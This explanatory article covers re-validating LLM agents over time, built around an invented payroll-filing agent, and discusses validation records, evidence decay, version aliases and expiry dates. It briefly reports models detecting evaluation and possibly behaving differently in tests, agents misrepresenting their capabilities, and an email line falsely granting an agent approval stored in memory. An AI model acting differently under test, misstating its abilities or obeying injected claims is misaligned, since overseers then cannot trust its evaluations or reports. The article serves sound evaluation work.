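# Re-validating LLM agents: when earlier evidence of competence in a domain no longer suffices

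## What it means for an agent to be validated in a domain, and how that status lapses

An LLM agent is a large language model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it carry out tasks in several steps. For example, a bank may use one to draft credit assessments, and a software company may use one to repair code. Before an agent takes over a kind of work, its owner usually tests it on examples of that work, and a good result becomes the reason for relying on it. Re-validation means gathering enough new evidence to rely on the agent again once the first result no longer suffices.

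The need arises in ordinary work. Tax filings, audits and annual renewals happen once or a few times a year, so an agent that passed its tests for one of them may not run until months later. The number of agents is also growing. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) cite the bank BNY's count of 20,000 employees building agents on its internal platform. They write that many institutions struggle to say in consistent terms which agents are in production and what those agents may do.

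### Agent, configuration, domain, validation

The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes agents as systems that can plan and take autonomous actions with effects on real-world systems. For testing, a closer definition helps. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a survey of research on validating agents, name three properties: the system keeps state from one step to the next, it acts through tools or by delegation, and its relevant behaviour is a whole sequence of steps, which they call a trajectory. They write it as

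τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T)),

where s_t is the state of the agent and its surroundings at step t (memory contents, retrieved documents, tool variables), a_t is the action at that step, and m_t holds notes on it, such as a timestamp or the version of the tool that supplied the data. A test of the last answer alone misses part of this. An agent can arrive at the right payroll total after writing a wrong figure into a client's database along the way, and the wrong figure stays there.

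Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the term agent harness for the software that processes a model's inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results, and holds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. An agent's configuration includes these and everything else that determines how it behaves at a given time. According to Hsu and colleagues, identifying a deployed agent requires at least the model and its version, the harness and its policy settings, the tools, the credentials and roles, the operating environment, the accountable owner, and the time at which this configuration was in force. The model's name is not enough because, as they point out, an agent with read-only credentials in a closed-off test environment carries a different risk from the same product with production credentials.

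A domain is a bounded kind of work under stated conditions, such as payroll filings for small employers in one country. Automated driving had an earlier version of this idea, because how much automation is safe on a road depends on the operating conditions. The bounds matter as much as the work, so an agent that correctly handles payroll filings for a bakery's twelve employees has not shown that it can do the same for a shipping company whose crews owe tax in four countries.

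Validation means showing by tests that a given configuration does a domain's work well enough for a stated use. In an invented example, an accounting firm has an agent that prepares and submits payroll filings for small employers in one country. On 12 January 2026, the firm runs the agent on 300 test cases, and it passes 294 of them, or 98 per cent. A case passes only if the correct return is in the test copy of the tax authority's system. The agent's own report of success is weak evidence of this. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database.

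Whether 98 per cent is "well enough" depends on what the six failures were. Hsu and colleagues propose minimum guarantees, called floors, that an agent must meet regardless of its average performance. Failing a safety floor blocks approval. If the agent sent an employee's tax to a stranger's account in one of the six cases, the firm might reasonably refuse to call the agent validated.

These definitions are conventions that no regulator has endorsed. Hsu and colleagues find no published standard for stating what a deployed agent may do in a form that others can test. American bank supervisors have had guidance on managing model risk since 2011, and on 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). One of those agencies, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, notes that the new text covers validation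 and monitoring but leaves out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

### Monitoring, authorisation and the checking of single answers

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement after a system has gone at least partly into operation. One of its six categories, functionality monitoring, covers whether the system continues to work as intended. This resembles validation, and the two support each other. Monitoring can catch problems that tests before release miss, because those tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. Rao and colleagues add that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

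Monitoring, however, provides evidence only while the agent is working. The payroll agent files nothing between January and July, so its monitoring log for those months is clean only because it is empty. Even when an agent is busy, an alert is weaker evidence than a test result. Mirto and colleagues distinguish detecting an anomaly, a statistical deviation from usual behaviour, from verifying that a system meets a requirement. A filing that triggers an alert for being unusual may still be correct, and monitoring may miss an error in a filing that looks normal.

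Authorisation is permission to act, such as a login, a role or the right to submit. It can outlast competence without anyone noticing, because a credential issued in January normally still works in July. A competent agent can also lack the right to file. Hsu and colleagues separate authorisation from competence in their scheme for platforms on which a company's staff assemble their own agents. Such a platform can guarantee that no agent on it exceeds a stated ceiling of autonomy or reaches data outside its authorised context, but they state explicitly that this guarantee covers containment, not the quality of any agent's work. Deciding how much an agent may do while its validation is in doubt is therefore separate from deciding whether the validation still holds.

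Checking a single answer is different from validating an agent. An accountant who goes through one July filing line by line and finds it right has shown only that this filing is right, and the next one may involve a pension scheme or a mid-month dismissal that the first did not. A validated agent still gets some cases wrong (about one in fifty, if the January rate carries over), so validation is no reason to skip the check on a filing where an error would be costly. Checked answers can together serve as a validation test if somebody selects them to cover the domain and counts the failures.

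### What lapses when nothing is forgotten

A language model with fixed weights does not lose competence just because it goes unused. Its competence resides in those weights, the numbers set during training, and ordinary use does not change them. If the provider loads the same file of weights six months later, the model is as competent as before. A payroll clerk returning after six months away, by contrast, has probably lost some memory of the order of the steps and the exceptions, and some feel for when a figure looks wrong.

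A January result can stop counting partly because the result and the agent are different things. It will always be true that this configuration passed 294 of 300 cases on 12 January, but that fact may no longer support a conclusion about the quality of a filing in July. Mirto and colleagues come nearest to stating this in the research literature. They call the characteristic failure evidence decay, in which a claim that was once justified about a system is no longer justified after its operating context has changed, even if the system has never failed one of its original tests. For the same reason, they tie the trigger for re-validation to the claim rather than to any one source of change.

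Age then matters as a proxy for change, because more could have changed over a longer gap. This is the argument for a validity window, a period after which a validation lapses even if nobody has noticed a change. But Mirto and colleagues observe that an old source can remain valid, as with static demographic data, and that a recent one can be wrong. Different results also do not always mean that something has changed. Agents often respond differently to the same input, so a rerun of the 300 cases on the afternoon of 12 January might have given 291 passes or 297.

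The configuration is one of four things that can change during the gap. The provider may retire the model, a vendor may alter a tool, or an administrator may expand a credential's permissions. Hsu and colleagues warn that a deployment can go from bounded to unbounded without an explicit decision by the institution that runs it.

Memory is also part of the configuration, but the argument from fixed weights does not apply to it. An agent that does no payroll work from March to June may spend those months answering clients' questions and storing notes, which it still has when it returns to payroll in July. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing the memory of long-running agents, describes how an old note can do damage when evidence supports a memory, the memory supports a claim, and a decision rests on the claim. When new evidence replaces the old, ordinary retrieval may still return the memory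 and the claim, and the agent gives an outdated recommendation. *PACMI* proposes marking the replaced record as superseded and the records that depend on it as needing verification, while keeping the original text for questions about the past. It is also hard to determine how long a note stays valid. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) on whether agents recognise that a memory no longer holds, uses a model to estimate the latest date on which each new fact still plausibly applies. A fact with a stated duration, such as six weeks, gets an exact expiry date, while a move to another city gets a date far in the future.

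The facts of the domain can also change, as when a legislature alters a rate or an authority publishes a new form. Fixed weights then become a weakness, because a model's training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. The model will keep producing the old rate unless something in the configuration supplies the new one.

The mix of requests can change even when the facts do not. A new tax rate changes the correct filing for a given request, whereas a new group of clients changes which requests arrive. Suppose the accountants take on several restaurants in spring. The rules on tips are the same as in January, but the 300 test cases contained hardly any tips, so the 98 per cent rate was measured on a different mix of work. Mirto and colleagues classify both kinds of change as drift, but they are worth distinguishing because the remedies differ.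 A change in the facts calls for corrected information, while a change in the mix of requests calls for test cases of a kind the old suite lacked.

Finally, the tests become less useful. If someone publishes the test cases, a later model may have trained on them, in which case a high score measures recall. Mirto and colleagues cite two benchmarks for software agents, SWE-rebench and ITBench, as evidence that refreshing the tasks to remove such contamination can materially change how systems rank. A private test suite avoids this problem, but it still goes out of date as the domain changes, because its answer key records what was correct when it was written.

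### The payroll agent in July

The firm next uses its agent on 20 July 2026, 189 days after the test. Since the test, the provider has replaced the model, the tax authority has changed a withholding table that employers use to work out how much tax to hold back from wages, and one of the agent's tools has begun returning data in a new format. The firm itself has changed nothing. Which of these changes should void the January result?

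Hsu and colleagues ask that any scheme of this kind sort changes into those that void a validation, those that call for a partial retest and those with no effect. Replacing the model looks like the clearest candidate for the first group, since all 294 passes came from the old one. But the new model may well do the work as reliably, and a rule that voids validation at every model update will require a firm with many agents to do a great deal of testing.

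The change to the withholding table is harder to classify. If the agent looks up the table for each filing, the change may not affect its work. If its instructions contain the old figures, or if it relies on what the model learned in training, every filing that uses the table may be wrong. Either way, the change makes the test suite out of date, because a correct filing will now fail any case whose expected answer is based on the old table. If a firm reran its 300 cases unchanged in July, an agent that filed correctly could score lower than before, while one still applying last winter's rates could score 98 per cent again.

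The new format might produce an error message, or it might cause a silent mistake, such as the agent reading gross pay instead of net because a column has moved. Only the filings that pass through the tool are at risk, which is a reason for a partial retest. But the new model first handles the new format in July, and neither change has a track record with the other present. Mirto and colleagues argue that agent failures often arise from the interplay of model, memory and tools, so evidence has to cover whole trajectories. Testing the model on old-format data and the tool on its own could miss a failure that the firm would encounter when the new model reads the new format.

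### How much research there is on validity over time

*Beyond Component Testing* also provides the best available measure of how little work addresses such questions. Mirto and colleagues searched five literature databases for papers first made public between January 2019 and March 2026. A paper's main contribution had to be validation, testing, monitoring or a related task, and its system had to act over several steps. The searches returned 5,187 records, and removing duplicates and records outside the dates left 4,767. One reviewer screened the titles and abstracts and kept 506. Citation searches and informal sources, such as blogs and conversations with other researchers, added 49 candidates. The reviewer then assessed the full texts of these 555 and included 262.

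Each paper then received one primary label according to what it mainly sets out to validate:

| Main object of validation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (does the agent do the task well?) | 105 | 40.1% |
| Safety (does it stay within limits of risk?) | 61 | 23.3% |
| Joint behaviour of several agents | 47 | 17.9% |
| Evidence for regulators and auditors | 35 | 13.4% |
| Validity over time | 14 | 5.3% |

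The last row covers papers on whether evidence still holds after updates, drift, accumulated memory and the ageing of benchmarks. The group's small size does not depend on one person's labelling. A second reviewer coded all 262 papers without seeing the first set of labels and agreed on 226 of them, giving a Cohen's kappa of 0.812 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). The second reviewer placed 10 papers in this group, and it has 15 after the two reviewers discussed their differences.

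Of the 14 papers, seven are among the 53 in the collection published before 2025, and seven are among the 209 published since the start of that year, so nearly all the growth in research on agents has been on other questions. Eight of the 14 contribute assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link a safety claim to its evidence. All eight were found only in IEEE Xplore, an engineering database whose assurance papers in this collection mostly concern autonomous and safety-critical systems rather than language-model agents. The coding does not record which papers involve language models, so the number directly relevant to an agent like the payroll one is unknown, but it is probably well below 14. Papers with other labels help little, since 209 of the 262 papers in the collection studied systems that do not adapt at all.

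These figures warrant some caution. One person screened the records, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected ones, so the selection may be skewed in ways that no one can now estimate. A paper that is mainly about behaviour but also covers drift is counted only under behaviour. Mirto and colleagues counted papers without appraising their quality, so even a small group could contain excellent methods. The collection closes in March 2026, before *STALE*, *PACMI* and the proposal by Hsu and colleagues appeared.

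Mirto and colleagues find no link between noticing a change and being obliged to act on it. They call for explicit expiry conditions for evidence that specify which kinds of change invalidate an earlier claim, which signals are sufficient warning and how much re-validation must follow. In their constructed example, the claim about a hospital agent is that it gives medication advice only on laboratory data less than 60 minutes old. If a panel of results is 105 minutes old, the agent cannot give advice until someone refreshes it. The claim itself lapses when the format of the laboratory tool or the freshness rule changes. They describe the 60-minute limit as an example value and present expiry conditions as a recommendation, not a finding. They report no test of whether an agent with such conditions fails less often than one without.

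Under a condition of this kind, a new withholding table might suspend the payroll agent's January result for every filing that uses the table, until the firm corrects the affected test cases and reruns them. The firm could apply this condition in July only if it had recorded in January which test cases used the table and where the agent got its figures.

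## The validation record: date, scope and configuration

The accounting firm's notes on its January test belong in a validation record, a stored account of what was tested, when, in which configuration, with what result, and under what conditions the validation lapses. When a request arrives, it must be possible to tell from the record when the agent last passed tests for this kind of work and whether those tests cover the request. An entry that reads "12 January, 98 per cent" is not enough, because it doesn't identify the agent or the work, and the date could be that of the tests or of the write-up.

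Published research often omits these details. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a review of 159 papers on language models in medicine. Of those papers, 96.9 per cent named the model version, but only 50.9 per cent gave the date of the queries, and 6.3 per cent reported on web access. For agents, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers on five kinds of disclosure. The average was 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for classical benchmarks. None of the twelve fully specified its harness, mainly because they identified software by labels whose contents can change later. The study was a small pilot, so the exact scores matter less than the incomplete harness specifications.

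### Dates that people run together

The age of the evidence is counted from the day the agent ran the test cases, but a record may lack this date. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for evaluation results, with few mandatory fields so that it can include older, incomplete results. According to the field lists in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), the format requires the model's name, but the time of the run is optional.

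A model's release date is a poor guide to how recent its training data is. *GPT-6 Astra*, AWS's page for that OpenAI model on its Bedrock cloud platform, lists a launch date of 8 September 2026 and a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. An agent that a firm builds on the model in September may have no information about a tax form published in June.

A model can have two knowledge cutoff dates. Anthropic gives one date for the end of a model's training data and another for the point up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025, so the model may have seen a few articles about a tax rule from April 2025 and many more about the rule it replaced. In Anthropic's *models overview*, the two dates are the same for one model and five months apart for two others, so a record should contain both.

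Test cases also have a date, and the most important detail is which rules their answer key follows. If the firm's staff wrote the 300 payroll cases in October 2025 for the 2026 rules, a record giving only the writing date would make the cases look out of date in January 2026, even though they were still current.

An activity log records when the agent last worked in the domain, but not whether it worked competently. If the payroll agent had filed returns every month until June, its validation would still date from January unless someone had checked those returns and counted the errors.

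The model's input may also contain a date for "today" that no person sets. Many models come with a chat template, code that assembles a request into the model's input, and this template often inserts the current date. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date, testing six openly available models on four benchmarks whose answers do not depend on it. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6 per cent of items switched between right and wrong. Accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points, because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day changed whether 4.3 per cent of items were answered correctly. None of the eleven evaluation programs and leaderboards they audited fixes the date by default or stores it as a field in the results.

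The models had between 3 and 24 billion parameters and were answering benchmark questions, so the figures may not carry over to a larger model working as an agent. Storing the date is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. Zahran and colleagues also recommend fixing the date. A payroll firm can do this in its tests but not in real work, because the agent has to know which month it is filing for.

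### The Agent Reliability Profile

The most detailed proposal for such a record is the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated as a working draft in September 2026. It describes a deployment, meaning one configuration that one institution runs for one purpose. A vendor's test report on the underlying product can serve as evidence inside a Profile but cannot replace it, because the vendor does not know which credentials and tools the institution has attached. For a deployment D, the scope of the claim is

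S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C).

T is the autonomy tier, from T0 (the agent only reads or suggests) to T4 (it acts without approval, and software blocks anything outside its limits). At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a listed hazard. The tier depends on what people do as well as on the settings. A deployment set up as T2 counts as T3 if the logs show that reviewers approve everything by reflex.

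O is the operating domain: the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction, operational scope and consequences of failure. A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited actions, drawn from twelve classes that range from reading data (A1) to creating other agents (A12). Submitting a tax return falls under A10 (regulatory filing), which Hsu and colleagues grade as irreversible and as having legal effect. C is the set of controls around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs.

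Each element can turn out to be false. The claim about actions fails if the agent's credentials allow a class outside A⁺, and the claim about controls fails if a control appears in the documentation but not in the running system. The issued Profile adds what somebody needs to judge the claim later:

P(D) = {S(D), E, F, V, I}.

E is the evidence, and F is the set of floors with the result for each. V, the validity function, sets a period and lists the changes that void the Profile or call for a partial retest. Whichever comes first applies. The period is one month in both of the draft's worked examples, a coding agent and an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime. I identifies the issuer, deployment, method and format version, and includes the signatures.

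Every material field also records whether someone measured the entry, derived it from the running configuration, extracted it from a signed document or vouched for it by name. If none of these applies, the entry is absent. Recording sources exposes contradictions. For example, if the policy grants read-only access but the credential can write, the Profile must show both. The source also matters months later, when an entry that rests on an employee's word deserves more suspicion than one that a program can read from the running system again.

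The Profile has two weaknesses for re-validation. It must include an issue time and a validity period, but not the model's knowledge cutoff or the date of the test cases, so a firm could have a Profile that meets the standard and still be unable to tell whether its answer key was current. The Profile is also untested, and Hsu and colleagues name compiling Profiles for real deployments as the next step. They report no evidence yet that two institutions would describe the same agent in the same way.

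### AgentHub and AgentEval

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a registry that stores similar information to help people and other agents find agents to reuse. Each version of an agent has a manifest listing its capabilities, inputs, outputs, permissions and dependencies. The registry stores the manifest under its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Test evidence is kept in separate records. Each record is tied to one version and one manifest hash, and contains the test's method, inputs and outputs. A new version therefore starts without evidence of its own, which is the right default for re-validation. A log that users can add to but not rewrite holds the version's status (active, deprecated, retired or revoked), with the time and reason for each change.

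AgentHub's manifest describes the agent as its publisher released it. It omits the credentials, client list and approval steps that the accounting firm adds, so a registry entry for the payroll agent would give the validation record part of the configuration and little of the scope. The software is an early prototype, and Pautsch and colleagues have so far tested only how well it finds agents.

Neither design fully deals with a record that was correct when somebody wrote it but no longer supports a decision. Gao (2026), in *AGENTEVAL*, builds a system around that problem. Its assessment record is

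R = (A, Γ, c, v, e, Ŷ, m, h),

where A is the agent's configuration, Γ the obligations it had to meet, c the test conditions, v the versions of the task, test environment and checker, e the retained evidence, Ŷ the results, m the status of the measurement (complete or interrupted, for instance) and h the origin and hashes of the files. Each time somebody opens a report, the system asks whether the record still qualifies for present use. It must pass four checks: the evidence belongs to this run and this agent, the files are intact, the system still supports the set of obligations, and the measuring software is the declared version. If any check fails, the system withholds the current report and leaves the old verdict as it was.

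Gao tested this on simulated business tasks such as refunds, introducing eight kinds of fault into copies of the records from six completed runs. A check of the hashes alone accepted 36 of the 48 altered records, because their files were intact but no longer matched the task specification, the checker or another part of the assessment. The full check rejected all 48. In the payroll case, somebody might replace the January answer key with July's and leave the results file untouched. The hash of the results would still match, but "294 of 300" would appear to describe cases that the agent never ran.

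Gao designed the faults, and the system was built to catch them, so the perfect score is little evidence that it would catch faults nobody foresaw. The checks also test only whether the parts of a record are consistent with each other. A record can pass all four even if the tax rules have changed and the agent would now fail half its cases.

### A full record for the payroll agent

The record below takes the scope, floors and source notes from the Profile. It treats the past result and present use separately, as AgentEval does. All its entries are invented.

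| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, released 18 November 2025 | Configuration |
| Model's knowledge | Reliable to March 2025; training data to July 2025 | Provider's document |
| Provider's filters and routing | Unknown | Absent |
| Harness, instructions, tools | Harness 4.2; instructions of 5 January 2026; ledger tool 2.1; rates tool 1.7; filing tool 3.0 | Configuration |
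| Memory | Empty at the start of each case | Configuration |
| Autonomy | T3: submits returns itself; hands over if data are missing or the tax due exceeds a set limit | Configuration |
| Domain | Monthly payroll filings for employers with up to 50 staff, in one country | Owner |
| Permitted actions | Read ledgers, calculate, submit returns and the tax payments that go with them | Configuration |
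| Prohibited actions | Change bank details, contact clients, alter permissions, create other agents | Configuration |
| Test cases | 300, from October 2025, following the rules in force from 1 January 2026 | Document |
| Test run | 12 January 2026, with that date also given to the model | Measured |
| Result | 294 passes, 6 failures, 0 unresolved | Measured |
| Result by group | Salaried staff only 140/140; hourly staff 91/92; starters and leavers 36/40; pension schemes 23/24; tips 4/4 | Measured |
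| Floors | No payment to a wrong account and no prohibited action in any case | Measured |
| Use of the withholding table | 212 cases, each with a lookup through the rates tool | Measured |
| Differences from real use | Test copy of the authority's system; no failed connections; no requests from outside the domain | Owner |
| Lapses | On 31 December 2026, or earlier after a listed change to the agent or the tax rules | Owner |
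| Issuer | Head of payroll, 14 January 2026 | Signature |
| Evidence | Full log of every case, with hashes | Measured |

The date of the agent's last real filing is missing on purpose. It changes with every use, so it belongs in the activity log.

Two entries give the firm information it could not get from a score. From the row on the withholding table, the firm can see in July that 212 expected answers need review and that the agent got its figures from a lookup, not from its training. The versions in the configuration rows matter because the same model can score very differently in different software. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on a general knowledge benchmark in one harness and 48.8 in another.

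A setting can also properly be recorded as "unknown". The format of Batzner and colleagues omits an unknown setting and explicitly records its absence, so that readers don't mistake a default value for a fact. Results can similarly be recorded as "unresolved". In Gao's main test, 30 complete runs produced 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 results that could not be determined from the evidence. The pass rate is 92 per cent if those five are excluded, 77 per cent if they all count as failures, and 93 per cent if they all count as passes.

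### Matching a request to the record

Leave aside for now everything that has changed since January, and suppose that three requests reach the firm on 20 July.

A bakery wants its monthly return for twelve salaried and hourly employees. The validation covers this request because the country, size, interval and action all match the record, and the agent passed 231 of the 232 test cases for these two kinds of employee.

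A client with a shop across the border wants the same return for the four people who work there. The validation does not cover this request, and a program can detect this by comparing the country in the request with the country in the record. Hsu and colleagues also want the agent to notice when a request is outside its domain and to stop, refuse or pass the request on. The payroll record provides no evidence that the agent can do this, because none of the 300 cases came from outside the domain. The program should therefore compare the countries before the agent starts.

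A fruit farm with thirty seasonal workers is a harder case, because it pays them by the crate and houses them on site, and tax is due on the value of the housing. The farm fits every entry under "domain", since it is a small employer in the right country and files monthly, but no test case involved pay by the crate or housing. Gao points out that, in general, two systems can agree on every observed run and still differ in any way under untested conditions. Extending a result to such conditions requires new evidence or an explicit assumption that links them to the tested ones.

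Such an assumption is available for part of the farm's request. If an accountant confirms that the law treats pay by the crate exactly like hourly wages once the monthly total is known, the hourly cases are relevant evidence. Nothing in the record justifies applying the tested cases to the housing. The farm's return is therefore not covered, even though it fits the written domain, and the firm should add housing to the list of exclusions until it has tested some cases. A system that can answer only "covered" or "not covered" would have accepted the return, so it also needs an "undecided" answer that refers the return to a person.

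AgentHub's one experiment bears on whether software could match a request to a record by comparing their wording. Pautsch and colleagues set up eight agents in four pairs with overlapping abilities and wrote 24 requests, each with one best agent. The best text search ranked that agent first for 20 of the 24 requests (83 per cent). Adding a stage in which the system interviewed the leading candidates about their abilities lowered that share to 74 per cent and raised the time per request from about half a second to 101 seconds. It also put the best agent among the top three more often, in 99 per cent of cases against 96. Pautsch and colleagues also observed agents misrepresenting what they could do.

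The experiment tested picking the best of eight agents, and every request had a right answer. Deciding whether any validation applies is a different task. Still, the results suggest using text search only to find the records worth looking at. The decision should rest on fields such as country, size and action, because the farm's request would be worded almost identically to the bakery's.

### How finely to divide domains

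The farm fell within the recorded scope because "small employers in one country" is a broad description. A broad description also hides weak spots inside the tested range. The payroll agent had a 98 per cent pass rate overall, but it passed only 36 of 40 cases for months in which somebody joined or left, a failure rate of 10 per cent instead of 2. The higher rate is the relevant one for a temporary-work agency, where people join and leave every month. Hsu and colleagues discuss the extreme case, platforms on which staff build their own agents, and conclude that one Profile for a whole platform would be "too broad to bind anything".

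The obvious remedy is to divide the domain into narrower use cases, and their draft lists 52 candidates in finance. It separates alerts about rapid movements of money from alerts about trade-based laundering, although both involve sorting alerts. It then subdivides each use case by customer group, data sensitivity, consequences of failure and jurisdiction.

Each added criterion multiplies the number of domains and leaves fewer test cases in each. If the firm divides its five groups of payroll cases by four sizes of employer and three legal forms, it will have 60 domains with an average of five test cases each. An agent that fails one case in five would pass all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a perfect score in one of these domains is weak evidence of competence. The four tip cases already have this problem, since an agent that gets one tip case in three wrong would have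 about a one-in-five chance of passing them all.

The firm can use more than one level. It can keep one domain for deciding which requests the agent may take, report results by group within it, and count a group as untested if it has fewer than a set number of cases. The groups should follow the ways the agent could fail. Tips and housing need their own groups because they involve rules and calculations that the other cases do not. Legal form probably does not need one, if a partnership and a company fill in the same return through the same tool. An accountant can make this judgement from knowledge of the domain, but it may be wrong, and a test log is not enough to make it. If a failure later turns up in only one kind of employer, the firm has a reason to split the group.

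No study in this literature compares coarse and fine divisions by the errors each misses, so any minimum number of cases is a judgment call. With a minimum of 20, the firm would count pension schemes as tested and tips as untested. It would also need new cases for the restaurants it took on in spring before the agent could file for them.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's memory

An agent's memory is an unreliable place to record that it has passed its payroll tests, because the memory changes during ordinary work. The agent may shorten "monthly filings for employers with up to 50 staff" to "payroll filings", which removes the limit. It may also store text from outside, such as a line in a client's email claiming that the agent has approval for foreign returns. Even an accurate note can later become false, as *PACMI* describes for memories whose evidence somebody has since replaced.

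The record should therefore be kept in a store that the agent cannot write to, and the firm's software should fill in the configuration from the running system, not from the agent's description of itself. AgentHub adds to its log without overwriting earlier entries. Batzner and colleagues make records permanent once accepted and handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions. If earlier entries are preserved in this way, the firm can later reconstruct what it believed at the time.

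The agent should also be unable to read some of the record. In AgentEval, the agent cannot access the expected answers or the checker. If the payroll agent could open the expected answers, a rerun of the 300 cases might measure only its ability to look them up. The agent does need to know its scope so that it can turn down a foreign return, but a read-only copy of the scope fields is enough.

### When the provider gives no exact model version

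The first row of the payroll record relies on the provider offering a name that always refers to the same model. Anthropic promises this for its model IDs in *Model IDs and versioning*, including undated ones such as claude-sonnet-4-6. For some earlier models, Anthropic also accepts aliases, which point to the most recent version. One of these, claude-sonnet-4-5, looks like an undated model ID but does not identify a fixed model.

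Other providers also use names whose underlying model can change. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes aliases that switch automatically to each new stable model. OpenAI updated the model behind chat-latest on 7 October 2026, and its *Changelog* shows that gpt-5.6 points to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name gpt-6-astra under fixed versions and aliases. Researchers often omit the version even when one exists. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 studies and found that only 7 gave a precise identifier.

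Suppose the firm had recorded only an alias in January. The result would then describe the service only as it was on the day of the test. In July the firm could not tell from the record whether the provider had replaced the model, so a rule that suspends the validation after a model change would never be triggered. If the agent then passed 280 cases instead of 294, the firm could not separate the effect of a new model from that of the ledger tool's new format.

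A few substitutes recover part of this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, says that claims about hosted models should include the date of access, the model or interface identifier, the text generation settings, any observable details of the provider's safety filters, and whether anyone reproduced the result after an update. Gao records the model name he requested alongside the one the provider returns with each response, which can reveal which model an alias pointed to. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade essays, had every model score the same twelve essays at the start and end of data collection and once in between, because several of its model names were aliases. If the firm stores a set of such answers, it can compare new ones with them in July.

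Specifying an exact version doesn't give complete protection either. Anthropic notes that routers, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed model can change and slightly alter its behaviour, so the payroll record has a row for them marked "unknown". Models also become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it named no longer answered queries when checked on 17 August 2026. Once a provider retires the January model, nobody can run it on new cases, and the firm's log is the only remaining evidence of how it handled a mid-month dismissal.

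## Elapsed time as a trigger

By 20 July, the test in the payroll record is 189 days old. If the firm has heard of no change to the model, the tools or the tax rules since January, its only reason to doubt the result is the general one that a lot can change in six months. Whether that is enough to suspend a validation depends on which period the firm counts and how often the things that affect a payroll filing change.

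### Three clocks

The firm could count elapsed time from the last validation, the last time the agent did payroll work, or the last known change to the agent or its domain.

Time since validation matters most when nobody knows of a change. Only changes between the January test and the filing could invalidate the test result, and a longer interval leaves more time for them to occur. The test covered a tool update made on 5 January, but not one made on 5 February.

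Time since the last known change is harder to interpret. If the firm knows that a vendor replaced the ledger tool after the test, the date of the replacement hardly matters, because the agent has not passed a test with the new tool. The change itself determines what to retest. A long period without known changes is evidence of stability only if somebody would have noticed a change. For example, 189 days without news is reassuring if the firm's staff read the provider's notices and the tax authority's bulletins.

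An idle period is a reason to re-validate an agent with fixed weights only because other things can change while nobody is observing its work. The agent does not lose skill without practice, as a human worker does.

### Idle time and unchecked work

Recent use of an agent is little better evidence of competence than no use at all if nobody checked the work. Use does expose some failures. For example, if an agent files an employer's tax returns, the tax authority's system will reject a return with a missing field. But it will accept one that shows too little tax withheld, and the employer may not hear about the error until the following year.

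A firm that checks its agent's work has some reason to extend an earlier validation, which a count of invocations alone does not provide. Suppose another firm's agent files 40 returns a month, and an accountant compares 20 of the June returns with the ledgers and finds them all correct. If an unnoticed change had made the agent get one return in five wrong, the chance of 20 correct returns would be about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). If the change had raised the failure rate only to one in twenty, the chance would be 36 per cent. Routine checks therefore catch a large drop in quality quickly but can miss a small one for months.

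Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, recount how the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its system still contained a trading algorithm that nobody had used for nine years. A new deployment reused a flag that the old code still monitored, and the old code began trading at unfavourable prices. The code became dangerous because the system around it had changed, not because it had sat unused, and nobody had reviewed the decision to keep it. Gilda and Gilda do not claim that an expiry date would have prevented the loss, but it would at least have given somebody an occasion to ask what the code was for.

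### The case for expiry dates

*Position* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate language models, makes the fullest argument for putting an expiry date on a test result. It starts from the premise that a score is a claim about a system under particular conditions, not a fixed property of that system. This is hard to dispute, since the payroll agent's 98 per cent already depends on the mix of test cases, the version of the ledger tool and the tax rules for 2026.

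The next premise is that conditions change, and their evidence for it is more mixed than it first appears. They cite an estimate that a fixed public test set lasts six to twelve months before models have trained on enough of it to make scores meaningless. This is a good reason to replace a test set before testing a new model, but not to doubt a score that an older model earned before the leak, because the leak can't change what that model had already been trained on.

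They also cite findings that small changes to a prompt's format can move accuracy by ten percentage points or more. A score therefore holds only for the configuration that produced it, regardless of how long ago the test was run, which supports a rule about configuration changes. Their remaining point, that the distribution of real inputs shifts away from the test distribution, most directly supports a time limit, because such a shift can happen without anyone changing the agent or announcing anything.

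The argument also assumes that people keep relying on old results unless something prompts them to stop. If they reliably reconsidered old results on their own, a printed expiry date would add nothing. Gilda and Gilda point to leaderboards that print a score from 2023 beside new ones without comment.

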